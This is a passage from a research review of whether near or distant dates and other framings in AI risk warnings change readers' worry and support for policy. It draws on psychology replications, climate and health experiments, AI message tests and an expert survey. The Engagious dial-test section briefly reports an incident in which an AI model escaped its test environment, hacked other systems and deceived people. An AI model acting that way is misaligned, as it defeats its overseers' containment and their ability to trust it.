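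The commentary also criticises how the laboratories ran the study. It says that many participants were inattentive, some were not tested in their native language, and some translations lost the intended meaning. It calls the methods of creating distance confusing, weak, or confounded with how pleasant the descriptions sounded.

Some of these faults could have hidden part of an effect, but probably not most of it. A fifth of participants failed the question about the date. If they had shown no effect, an overall d of 0.08 would imply only about 0.10 among the rest, but the estimate without them was still 0.08. Effects did not differ noticeably between countries or languages, although that comparison can't rule out scattered misunderstandings. Adjusting for pleasantness moved the effect of time only to 0.12.

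The complaint about weak manipulations has more support. In a preregistered study published in 2021, Sánchez and colleagues tried much harder to make participants think about the date. They asked students at the University of California, Davis, to "travel in time" to one day or one year ahead, pick out the correct date, and spend a full minute imagining their lives on it. Excluding students who got the date wrong or failed other checks left 485. Those who imagined a year ahead chose an average of 13.88 purposes out of 25, compared with 12.60 for those who imagined the next day. The effect was d = 0.28 (interval 0.10 to 0.46), so a random person in the one-year group had about a 58% chance of a more abstract score than a random person in the one-day group.

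If the two studies measured the same effect, chance would produce a gap this large between their estimates only about one time in twenty, so the more involving procedure may well have made a difference. But within the multi-lab project, laboratories whose participants felt a larger difference in distance did not find larger effects on abstraction. And if the California study counts in the theory's favour, Bar-Anan's larger study should count against it. The precision-weighted average of the three big tests of temporal distance is about d = 0.05, but their results differ so much that this is only a rough guide.

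The commentary also questions the check on how distant the times felt. This criticism is partly right, because participants rated the distances used in an experiment they had not taken part in. Their ratings show that next year feels further off than tomorrow, but not that people kept the year in mind while filling in the form.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* reports an effect of time on abstraction in both a reanalysis of some of the multi-lab project's data and a new replication. But the project also found an effect. For anyone writing about AI, the size of the effect matters more than whether there is one, and a second significant result does not by itself show that the effect is large.

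Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises concerns about design and measurement, and argues that researchers should revise theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them successes or failures. Construal-level theory has room for revision because the Behavior Identification Form covers only the difference between why and how people act, while the theory also says that people sort distant things into broader categories and attend to causes more than effects. Calderon and colleagues themselves mention recent work suggesting that a modified version of the form may show larger and more reliable effects of time.

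### What follows for AI warnings

A date in an AI warning is more like the wording used in the multi-lab project than like the California procedure, which had participants find a day on a calendar and spend a minute imagining their lives on it. Someone who sees "2060" in an article just reads on. If that extra effort explains the larger effect in California, the multi-lab project's smaller estimate is the better guide to how a date in an article affects readers.

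For a date to affect a reader's worry through abstraction, it would have to change how abstractly she thinks, and that would have to change how much she worries. Suppose the date changes abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations. For this to change her worry by d = 0.16, about the smallest effect that Menon and Zhang could reliably have detected from a single vignette, each standard deviation of abstraction would have to change worry by two standard deviations, which is implausibly strong. Even with the California estimate of 0.28, each would have to change worry by almost 0.6. Unless temporal distance affects how people think about AI catastrophes very differently from how they think about household chores, abstraction is unlikely to be the main way a date changes how much readers worry.

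The replication's participants may differ from people reading about AI risk. They imagined their own everyday actions, such as painting a room, and none read a warning or said how worried they were. Their average age was 21.6, and most of the laboratories gave course credit for taking part. A 45-year-old machine learning researcher reading about loss of control over AI is in a very different position, and nobody has run this test on such people.

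The time spans also differ. Even a near date such as 2029 is further away than "next year", the distant condition in these experiments. If anything beyond a year feels remote, 2029 and 2060 might both prompt abstract thinking, and the difference between them would be even smaller than 0.08. But Soderberg and colleagues found that the size of the effect depended on how far apart the two times were, and three decades is a much longer gap than one year. The replication doesn't show which consideration matters more.

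Studies of how temporal distance affects judgments test the theory only partly, because a date could affect judgments by some route other than abstraction. The theory's predictions have held up poorly here too. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether distance makes people judge good and bad deeds more extremely. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (Žeželj and Jokić, 2014) reports four larger studies that found no systematic effect of temporal distance. Social distance did have the effect that Eyal, Liberman and Trope had originally reported.

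The original researchers, Eyal, Liberman and Trope, replied with new data in *Thinking of Why a Transgression Occurred May Draw Attention to Extenuating Circumstances*. They suggest that asking why someone did wrong can bring excuses to mind. This is sensible, but it also means abstract thinking could make a judgment either harsher or milder.

*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, a 2025 talk at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), reported a broader check. The researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen published construal-level studies with samples 2.5 times the original size, 6,513 people in total. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was below r = 0.10, or about d = 0.2. The original studies may therefore have greatly overestimated many of the effects on judgment and behaviour that made the theory attractive to people who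 write about climate, health or AI.

These results don't rule out an effect of dates on perceived risk. Time discounting and disbelief could both change a reader's response without making her think more abstractly, and the multi-lab project tested neither.

The replication suggests that a near date does little to make readers picture the danger in detail. Telling people to think concretely or abstractly changed their answers by d = 1.42, almost eighteen times as much as changing the temporal distance. Some participants may have just been following instructions, but a writer who wants readers to have a concrete picture would still do better to describe one than to rely on the year.

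## Experiments that made climate change and health risks seem closer

A nearer date could make people feel more endangered even if it barely changes how abstractly they think. Health and climate communication researchers have tested this by making a danger seem closer, then asking people how likely it was, how much it worried them or what they would do about it. Only a few of these experiments changed time alone. Many changed the danger's location, or several kinds of distance at once, so they are weaker evidence of how the date in an AI warning affects perceived risk.

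### Every day, every year, tomorrow or a year from now

Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, ran three experiments with American undergraduates. In the first, 46 students read that a significant number of people catch mononucleosis (glandular fever) either "every day" or "every year". Students who read "every day" put their own chance of catching it at 22% on average, while those who read "every year" put it at 5%. In the second experiment, 64 students read about radiation from mobile phones, and the averages were 68% for "every day" and 26% for "every year". The difference in the second experiment is a d of about 1.65, twice the usual threshold for a large effect.

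The daily wording also narrowed the gap between how students rated their own risk and how they rated other people's. Students who read "every year" gave the average undergraduate a 21% chance of catching mononucleosis, four times the chance they gave themselves. Those who read "every day" gave the average undergraduate 26% and themselves 22%. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg found a similar gap between people's worries about jobs in general and about their own jobs.

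But a significant number of people every day adds up to far more than a significant number every year. Chandran and Menon asked students what they understood by "significant number", and those in the "every day" group had inferred that a larger share of people was at risk. Students may therefore have felt more endangered because they thought the illness was more common, without it seeming any closer in time.

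Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, removed this ambiguity by giving the number of deaths. They asked 48 Australian students to rate 11 causes of death twice, a week apart, once with daily figures and once with yearly ones (for cancer, 100 deaths a day and 36,500 a year). Average ratings were higher with the yearly figures for all 11 causes, with an overall difference of about d = 0.33. Bonner and Newell attribute this to ratio bias, the tendency to react to the size of a number without adjusting enough for its denominator, here a day or a year.

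Chandran and Menon mention two other experiments, which they did not report in full, where the daily wording still made the risk seem higher when the numbers were equivalent. The disagreement is unresolved, but the missing numbers may explain much of the gap between 22% and 5%.

Their third experiment is closer to the question about AI. They gave 153 students texts about heart disease, and about half of these texts said what would happen either "tomorrow" or "a year from now". This avoids most of the counting problem, because neither phrase is a rate. Some students read that a significant number of people would succumb to heart disease, and others that a significant number would avert it. These were the average answers:

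| Measure | Succumb, tomorrow | Succumb, a year from now | Avert, tomorrow | Avert, a year from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own risk (0–100) | 48 | 37 | 37 | 45 |
| Worry (1–7) | 5.18 | 4.45 | 3.17 | 3.72 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 3.75 | 2.83 | 3.23 | 3.63 |
| Intention to take precautions (1–7) | 4.19 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 3.79 |

When the text was about people falling ill, "tomorrow" raised all four averages, by roughly d = 0.7 for anxiety and 0.4 for intentions. When the text was about people escaping the disease, "tomorrow" lowered all four. Intentions fell by as much as they had risen with the first text, and the other three fell by less than they had risen. A near date seems to make whatever the message describes feel closer, whether the outcome is good or bad.

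This is the clearest support for the urgency hypothesis among these experiments, but it is statistically weak. Each version had only about 19 readers, so a difference had to reach about d = 0.53 to be significant, even on Chandran and Menon's one-sided tests. The differences in perceived risk and anxiety were significant, while those in worry and intentions narrowly missed significance. As with the early experiments on abstraction, significant results from samples this small probably exaggerate the true effect.

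### Years in warnings about climate change

Laura Rickard, Janet Yang and Jonathon Schuldt ran the climate experiment that most resembles Menon and Zhang's. In *Here and now, there and then* (2016), they used "departure dates", the years after which a region's climate will be unlike anything on record. Participants in New York State and Singapore read a mock news article saying that either New York City or Singapore would reach this point in a randomly assigned year: 2020, 2047 or 2066. The researchers then measured participants' risk perception, feelings and support for climate policies.

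The year and city they read about made the most difference to US conservatives. According to the University of Maine's *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions*, conservatives supported climate policies most after reading about New York City in 2066, the version nearest in space but furthest in time. Political ideology mattered less among the Singaporeans. Yang suggested in the University at Buffalo's *Changing the message could help communicate dangers of climate change* (2016) that some dates might be "too close, too fear-inducing".

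The climate result is too uncertain to establish a pattern with Menon and Zhang's study, in which the most distant year, 2060, was also the one that significantly raised worry. Maine Public put the climate sample at about 400 people in two countries. If half were American and a third of those were conservative, each version had about 11 conservative readers, and a simple comparison of any two versions would be significant only if they differed by d ≈ 0.9. An analysis that used everyone's political views would be more sensitive. Still, one of the six versions was bound to come out highest, and the researchers wanted the result replicated.

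Even if the finding holds up, fear may not explain it. A conservative who doubts that climate change is serious might have found 2066 easier to believe than 2020, which was only a few years away. That would fit the disbelief hypothesis, whereas Yang's explanation assumes that readers believed the early date and recoiled from it.

Disbelief is less of a problem in experiments that keep the year the same and change only the wording. *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats* (Tetik and Faro, 2025) compared giving a date with giving the number of years left. Some participants read that at current rates of deforestation the Amazon rainforest would become a savannah by 2064, and others read that this would happen in 41 years. The time until then felt slightly shorter to those who read the number of years (d ≈ 0.2). In an experiment with 800 people, giving the number of years also made the time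 until Andean bears went extinct feel shorter (d ≈ 0.4). When the text predicted a healthy bear population, the wording made no significant difference.

The wording also had a small effect on what people did. Tetik and Faro had a news app send 23,035 users a notification that drought would displace 700 million people, either "by 2030" or "in 7 years". 1.9% of users clicked on the first version and 2.5% on the second. The sample was large enough to make this small difference statistically significant, but users may have clicked out of curiosity rather than worry.

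In another experiment, 295 people chose between a charity for Andean bears and one for sea turtles, knowing that one participant's choice would receive $100. When the text gave the bears' extinction date as a number of years left, 54% chose the bears, compared with 41% when it gave a calendar year. People shifted their support towards the threat that felt closer, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have given more overall, because everyone had to pick one of the two charities.

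Tetik and Faro found that 93% of news articles on climate change use calendar dates. They think stating the number of years left works because readers feel time counting down, according to King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026). A writer on AI could do the same by replacing "by 2060" with "within 34 years", without making the forecast any earlier.

### Closer in space, or in several ways at once

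*Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?* (2018), a later study by the team behind the departure-date experiment, made the Maldives seem nearer to some participants than to others. The first group judged the islands to be closer and described the effects of climate change there in more concrete language, but did not support climate policies any more strongly.

A larger experiment, *Taking climate change here and now* (2018), gave 1,086 adults either a nearby, familiar example of the effects of climate change or a distant, unfamiliar one. With the nearby example, people on the left and right differed less in how they perceived climate change. But their values and cultural outlook predicted their support for policies whichever example they read.

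Jones, Hine and Marks (2017), in *The Future is Now*, write that people see climate change as uncertain, far in the future, happening in distant places and affecting people unlike themselves. These are the four kinds of distance in construal-level theory. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 333 Australians to a message that made climate change seem either close or distant. With that sample size, a difference had to reach about d = 0.22 to be significant.

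*A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) cites this study as one in which reducing distance led to more environmentally friendly behaviour or policy support. The study's messages dealt with several kinds of distance, so changing only the date may not have the same effect.

Keller and colleagues found 84 studies of psychological distance and climate change, 51 of them experiments. They contrast Jones's result with an experiment that reduced engagement (Halperin and Walton, 2018) and one that had no effect (Mildenberger, Lubell and Hummel, 2019). Some experiments failed to make climate change feel closer, which may explain some of the failures to change behaviour. Their search mostly covered published work, where significant results are more common, so the full record may be even less favourable.

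Keller and colleagues also reviewed evidence that children who put questions to a panel of climate experts tended to place present-day effects further away in space than future ones. According to construal-level theory, an event that is close in time should normally seem close in space too. If people don't think about climate change that way, an earlier date might make a reader picture a disaster that happens sooner but to someone else.

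Some messages may also have been unable to make climate change seem much closer. Opinion polls suggest that most people already think it is happening now and nearby.

### Why feeling closer to a risk rarely increases support for policy

Several of these experiments made a danger feel closer without increasing support for policies against it, probably partly because people judge a policy by more than the size of the danger. A carbon tax costs money and gives the government more to do, and someone who objects to either can become more worried about climate change and still oppose the tax. That would explain why, in the 2018 experiment with 1,086 adults, a nearby example brought the perceptions of people on the left and right closer together, while their values still predicted their policy views.

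People also need to think the policy will work. In *The perceived psychological distance of climate change impacts*, Singh, Zwickle and colleagues (2017) studied support for measures to adapt to climate change, such as preparing a community for its effects. They report that people's beliefs about when those effects would arrive did not influence their support, even after taking their concern into account. Among people who doubted that the measures would be effective, support depended less on how close and worrying climate change seemed. The study was not an experiment on dates, so it can't establish cause and effect, but it makes sense that someone who thinks flood defences are useless wouldn't be more willing to pay for them if floods were expected in 2030 rather than 2060.

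The health experiments instead measured willingness to take small steps that a person can take alone. In the one on mobile phones, Chandran and Menon varied how difficult the suggested precautions were. Students who read "every year" were more willing to learn about the problem and sign up for a newsletter if the precautions were easy, while those who read "every day" were equally willing either way. Someone frightened of heart disease can change her diet tonight, but addressing climate change requires millions of other people, and their governments, to act too.

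Deadlines do sometimes increase support for climate policy. The University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes an experiment by Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse with more than 1,000 participants. Some read a news article with the widely reported 2018 claim that humanity had 12 years to prevent climate catastrophe. They saw climate change as more severe than a control group did, and were more supportive of making it a government priority. They also felt more able to do something about it, individually and together.

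The control group read nothing, however, so the article as a whole may have caused these differences, with the deadline adding little. A third group read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it. This group also felt more able to act than the control group, but was not significantly more supportive of political action. The university does not report a direct comparison of the two articles, which would be needed to isolate the deadline's effect. Comparing each article separately with the control group is not enough, as with Menon and Zhang's three dates.

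The deadline "twelve years to act" also implies that action is still possible, whereas "the climate will leave its historical range in 2020" does not. That may be why Kohl and Stenhouse found no sign of the despair that Rickard and Yang feared an early date would cause.

### When a frightening message lowers belief

A frightening message can also make readers doubt that the danger is real. In 2011, the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published two experiments in which dire messages about global warming made people more sceptical of it if they strongly believed that the world is fair, or if the researchers had prompted them to think so. In the first, students read an article that ended either with devastating consequences or with possible solutions. Feinberg and Willer proposed that catastrophe striking innocent people contradicts the belief in a just world, and that some readers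 protect this belief by rejecting the science.

Both samples had fewer than 100 people, and the result depends on a difference between types of reader, which is harder to detect reliably than an average effect. The first experiment varied how hopeless the message was. In the second, everyone saw the same dire videos, and the researchers varied only whether they had prompted people to see the world as fair. The experiments support the idea that readers can respond to a threat by disbelieving it, but neither varied how soon the harm would come, so they do not show that an early date has this effect.

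Kohl and Stenhouse's experiment gives some evidence against a general backlash, because readers of the deadline article saw climate change as more severe. This doesn't contradict Feinberg and Willer, since the average can rise even if a minority of readers become more sceptical. Huang and colleagues' prison-sentence experiment found few such people, but a long prison sentence doesn't threaten belief in a fair world the way mass death does.

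Tetik and Faro cite stronger evidence that closeness can increase belief. In a 63-country study by Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), reducing psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change more than any other intervention. For most readers, then, making climate change feel closer probably does not make it less believable. Critics of deadlines also worry about what happens after a predicted disaster fails to arrive. The Swaddle quotes a 2019 paper that warns of "cry-wolf responses", which an experiment lasting a few minutes can't detect.

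### Does the evidence carry over to AI?

Participants in these experiments had little reason to doubt that the danger existed. Heart disease kills people every day, so students had no reason to dispute a statement that it would kill people tomorrow. Scientists have measured the warming of the climate and agree on its cause, and Rickard's team took its departure dates from research published in *Nature*. Someone who doubts that New York's climate will depart from its historical range in 2020 can still accept that it is warming.

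Transformative AI has no comparable record. Experts disagree about when it will arrive, and some readers may doubt that it will arrive at all. A reader who rejects 2029 as the date may have little reason to keep worrying about 2035 or 2040 instead. An early date is therefore more likely to make readers disbelieve a warning about AI than one about the climate, and near dates would probably be less effective with readers who are sceptical of AI than the climate experiments suggest. This objection mostly doesn't apply to readers who already expect transformative AI within a few years.

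People's opinions on AI may also be less fixed. Americans have argued about climate change for decades, largely along party lines, and most have had time to form a view of climate policy. If fewer people have a firm view on how to regulate AI, a message could change their opinions more than it would on climate. Menon and Zhang's results offer little support for this, since their dated warnings left policy preferences unchanged. However, their questions were about jobs and welfare, where political loyalties are also long-standing.

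The finding that people need to think a policy will work to support it applies more directly to AI. A warning that nobody yet knows how to keep transformative AI under human control may be true, but readers could conclude that no policy would help, and a near date would leave even less time to find one. Adding a specific measure that governments could take before the date might increase policy support more than moving the date would, though none of these experiments tested that on AI.

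## Messages about present AI harms compared with messages about future catastrophe

Many experiments on AI warnings compare different harms rather than the same harm at different dates. Some participants read that AI spreads misinformation or puts people out of work, and others read that it might one day wipe out humanity. The present harms usually cause more concern. This result cannot show that warnings work better when the danger is near, because losing a job this year and human extinction decades from now differ in much more than their dates. Even so, people often cite it as evidence for that claim.

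### Why people read these studies as evidence about nearness

People who argue about AI often separate its present harms from its future ones. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that contrasted "tomorrow's AI doomsday" with the risks AI poses "today". *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites several of the studies below to argue that the harms that move people to act are "concrete and proximate".

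A study that compares messages about present AI harms with messages about future catastrophe changes more than the date of the harm. "Proximate" can mean local, familiar or personal as well as soon, and the two harms differ in all these ways. They also differ in severity, since extinction would kill everyone, while a biased hiring program denies some applicants a job. Present harms also seem more certain, because people have documented biased programs and nobody has seen AI destroy a civilisation.

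An example about job loss makes the problem easier to see. Suppose four groups each read one warning and rate their worry from 0 to 100. The ratings are invented.

| Warnings compared | Average worry | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss by 2028, extinction by 2060 | 60 and 42 | Date, kind of harm, severity and certainty |
| Job loss by 2028, job loss by 2060 | 60 and 56 | Date |
| Job loss by 2060, extinction by 2060 | 56 and 42 | Kind of harm, severity and certainty |
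| Extinction by 2028, extinction by 2060 | 38 and 42 | Date |

Most published studies make a comparison like the one in the top row, where the gap in worry is 18 points. Moving job loss from 2028 to 2060 lowers worry by 4 points, and then changing the harm to extinction lowers it by another 14. If the harm is changed first, worry falls by 22 points, and then moving extinction from 2028 to 2060 raises it by 4, because these imaginary readers find extinction by 2028 hard to believe. A nearer date therefore raises worry about job loss by 4 points but lowers worry about extinction by 4, and the top row alone shows neither effect.

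Comparing job loss "now" with job loss "later" would still mix the effects of timing and certainty, because readers can check whether AI is taking jobs now. Comparing two future dates mostly avoids this problem, so Menon and Zhang's experiment is better evidence about the effect of dates than anything in this section.

### Do headlines about extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics often say that AI extinction warnings distract the public from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments, with hypotheses and methods registered in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, with no repeat participants.

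Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening text on a single topic: existential threats, immediate dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. However, this rewriting can't make extinction and misinformation equally severe or certain.

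Participants then answered questions about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. From May, participants also rated how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi added these questions because they realised the capability question might mix likelihood and impact.

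The extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they increased AI's perceived capability to cause it by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, about as much as if one participant in four had moved up a point. If the standard deviation was 1.2, a plausible figure for such a scale, the effect was small (d a little over 0.2). The June experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which a proportional shift would have been about 0.56 points. The actual shift was 0.31, and it was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

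If extinction headlines distracted people, they should have lowered concern about immediate harms. These are the effects, compared with the control group:

| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
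| Likelihood (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only negative effect was on impact in May. It narrowly missed significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The 95% intervals for June, calculated from the unadjusted p-values, run from about −0.2 to 0.3 for likelihood and about −0.2 to 0.4 for impact. A fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is therefore unlikely, at least with the June procedure.

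The February result suggests that worry about catastrophe can spread to other harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, treats the experiments as an example of a general pattern in which one worry does not displace another. The evidence that worry spreads is weaker than the evidence that messages about catastrophe distract little from present harms, because only the February increase was significant after adjustment.

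These results concern what individuals think just after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they don't show whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A government office with ten staff may have to choose which of two risks to work on, even if voters can worry about both.

### Why immediate risks got higher ratings

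The experiments are also well known for the finding that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks than about potential future catastrophes, as Gilardi says in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. This result is easier to mistake for evidence about nearness. In the June experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them, than existential ones.

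People were randomly assigned headlines to read, but in June everyone rated both kinds of risk. The gap between the ratings is therefore a survey finding about different harms, and it could exist even if timing didn't matter to people. They may think AI is more likely to spread misinformation than to end civilisation, whenever either might happen.

The likelihood question also favoured immediate harms because it covered only the next ten years. Someone certain that AI would cause a catastrophe in 2045 should have given catastrophe a low likelihood rating, however concerned she was.

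Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is odd if they were thinking of human extinction. The rating scale may partly explain this. Someone who rates widespread misinformation 8 out of 10 can rate extinction only two points higher, even if she thinks it would be a thousand times as bad.

### Ranking eighteen warnings

Advocates of AI regulation want to know what will get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

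The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, which makes people choose between messages instead of rating them separately. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

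Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). One simple way to score a message is to take its "most compelling" picks, subtract its "least compelling" picks, and divide by its appearances. A message with 1,200 "most" picks and 500 "least" picks would score about 0.2. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise take a score of zero to mean that people chose a message as best and worst about equally often.

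Messages about jobs performed best overall, followed by those about children, while those about existential risk performed worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups but fourth of six among 18–24-year-olds, so Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their results when they write in the abstract that it performed worst "across all demographics".

MaxDiff reveals preferences between messages well because people can't call everything important. But every "most" pick comes with a "least" pick, so some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would make people act. A message about extinction could persuade many people and still finish last because messages about jobs persuaded more. So extinction can come last here even though Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read those headlines with a control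 group that read none, while Trippenbach's participants always compared one warning with others.

With only three messages per theme, one badly worded sentence can also drag down a theme's average. This happened with mental health, where an unpopular message described AI as a good therapist that eventually made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have averaged zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than its presentation, but three messages about extinction are too few to establish that none would work.

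### What could explain the ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and living costs probably helped the messages about jobs. They describe children's safety as a concern both political parties share, and report that people in focus groups repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers whose suicides the news had linked to AI chatbots. The focus groups also gave a reason for caution about the jobs messages, because people cared deeply about their work but rarely saw a threat to it as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

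The ranking of the themes by persuasiveness does not match how near the harms are in time. Much of the job loss people fear from AI has yet to happen, while inequality and mental health problems already exist, but messages about those two existing problems were among the less persuasive. Jobs and children are both topics that readers can easily connect with their own lives.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for how existential risk ranked. One is that people avoid reminders of their own death. But weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, and messages about them did moderately well. Avoiding such reminders may reduce interest in extinction, but it can't easily explain the ranking by itself.

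They also suggest exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate the growth of anything that keeps multiplying. People with this bias would find it hard to believe that AI could improve fast enough to be transformative within a few years, which would give the disbelief hypothesis a specific cause. The message test did not examine this, but researchers could measure how well participants understand exponential growth and see whether those who understand it better find early dates more plausible.

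Their remaining explanation is the self-reference effect, in which people engage more with what they can relate to themselves. It best fits the success of the messages about jobs and children. But the effect doesn't necessarily depend on when a harm would happen, since a mother can easily relate a danger in 2045 to her daughter, who will be an adult by then.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their use of these theories is "inferential" and that they have no direct experimental evidence of the effects in AI communication. Their study shows which of 18 messages people preferred. To find out why, they would have needed to vary or measure the proposed causes, for instance by describing the same catastrophe with and without deaths.

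### A British trial that put the environment first

A trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, weakens the case for "jobs first" as a general rule. In March 2026 the group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index with a top score of 100, environmental damage scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

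Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other about which theme ranks first. Extinction ranked last in both, despite their different countries and methods, so it is more likely to be a weak theme for getting the general public to act. We can't tell from either result whether extinction in 2030 would be a weaker theme than extinction in 2060. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned to compare kinds of harm such as job loss, AI warfare and surveillance, but did not propose varying their dates.

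In Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, Social Change Lab suggests that the environmental message did so well because a data centre needs planning permission, water and the approval of elected officials, which gives residents something specific to oppose. That would fit the climate research in which people's support for measures depended on whether they thought the measures would work. An extinction warning doesn't give people a specific target like this, even if it includes an early date.

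Social Change Lab also found that anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety was. This suggests that a message can raise worry but get few people to sign a petition, although the association does not prove that anger causes action.

### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

Campaigners also use focus groups, which are quicker and cheaper than large experiments. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message, so researchers can see which passages they like.

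Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as job loss, data centres and harm to children, then moving to emerging problems, future catastrophes and finally regulations that would help. Engagious had assumed before the research that it should start with current concerns and use the credibility gained to introduce catastrophic risks. Its summary doesn't describe any group that heard the same material in another order, so we can't tell from it whether putting the nearest danger first made a difference.

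In the July round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed the future problems as fearmongering.

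A real incident could plausibly do this without making the predicted catastrophe any closer. It gives readers a reason to think that AI can behave dangerously at all, which the disbelief hypothesis suggests many of them doubt. If so, a writer could use an example from 2026 to make a warning about 2060 more believable, and would not need to bring the date forward.

But Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It did not randomly assign people to the July or August script. The incident, the other changes, or a difference between the people who attended could have contributed to the better reception in August.

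Engagious's summary doesn't say who commissioned the tests, though it reads as advice for people who want regulation. Engagious also doesn't report the number of participants or the dial scores, so readers can't check the word "sizable". It did test an opposing "techno-optimistic" script, but says the script contained many weak arguments, so its poor reception is not strong evidence that opponents of regulation would lose the debate. Because of these limits, the tests can't replace a randomised comparison, but they are a useful source of ideas from people who write messages for a living.

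One finding from July does match the experiments on dates. Participants supported six specific policies, including tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If people support such policies without that worry, making catastrophe seem nearer may do little to increase their support.

Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, and many were horrified. Machine learning researchers are more likely to have known about it, so it would probably change their minds less.

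## Survey questions that give AI risk a time limit

The experiments on AI messages recruited members of the general public. The closest thing to a randomised test on machine learning researchers is a survey in which some estimated the chance that AI will ever cause human extinction, and others the chance that it will do so within 100 years. The time limit lowered the estimates slightly, but it should have done so even if it did not change how urgent the danger seemed. The survey is more useful for showing how much a question's wording can change the date by which researchers expect advanced AI.

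AI Impacts ran its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) in October of that year. It invited people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offered them $50, and received answers from 2,778, or 15% of those it reached. Katja Grace and her colleagues published the peer-reviewed results two years later in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so most were probably not campaigners on either side.

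### A 100-year limit on extinction

The survey had three versions of its question about extinction, and no respondent saw more than one. Each asked "What probability do you put on" a given cause leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed as follows:

| Cause | Time limit | Respondents | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
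|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the last column in one place as "at least" 10% and in another as "greater than" 10%. "At least" must be right, because if 51% of people had answered more than 10% to the second version, its median would be above 10%.

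The first and third versions differ only in the time limit. With the limit, the mean answer was 1.8 percentage points lower (Cohen's d of about 0.08), and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time. The share of people who answered at least 10% was 6 percentage points lower, a gap that chance would produce only 1–3% of the time. The limit therefore probably lowered the answers.

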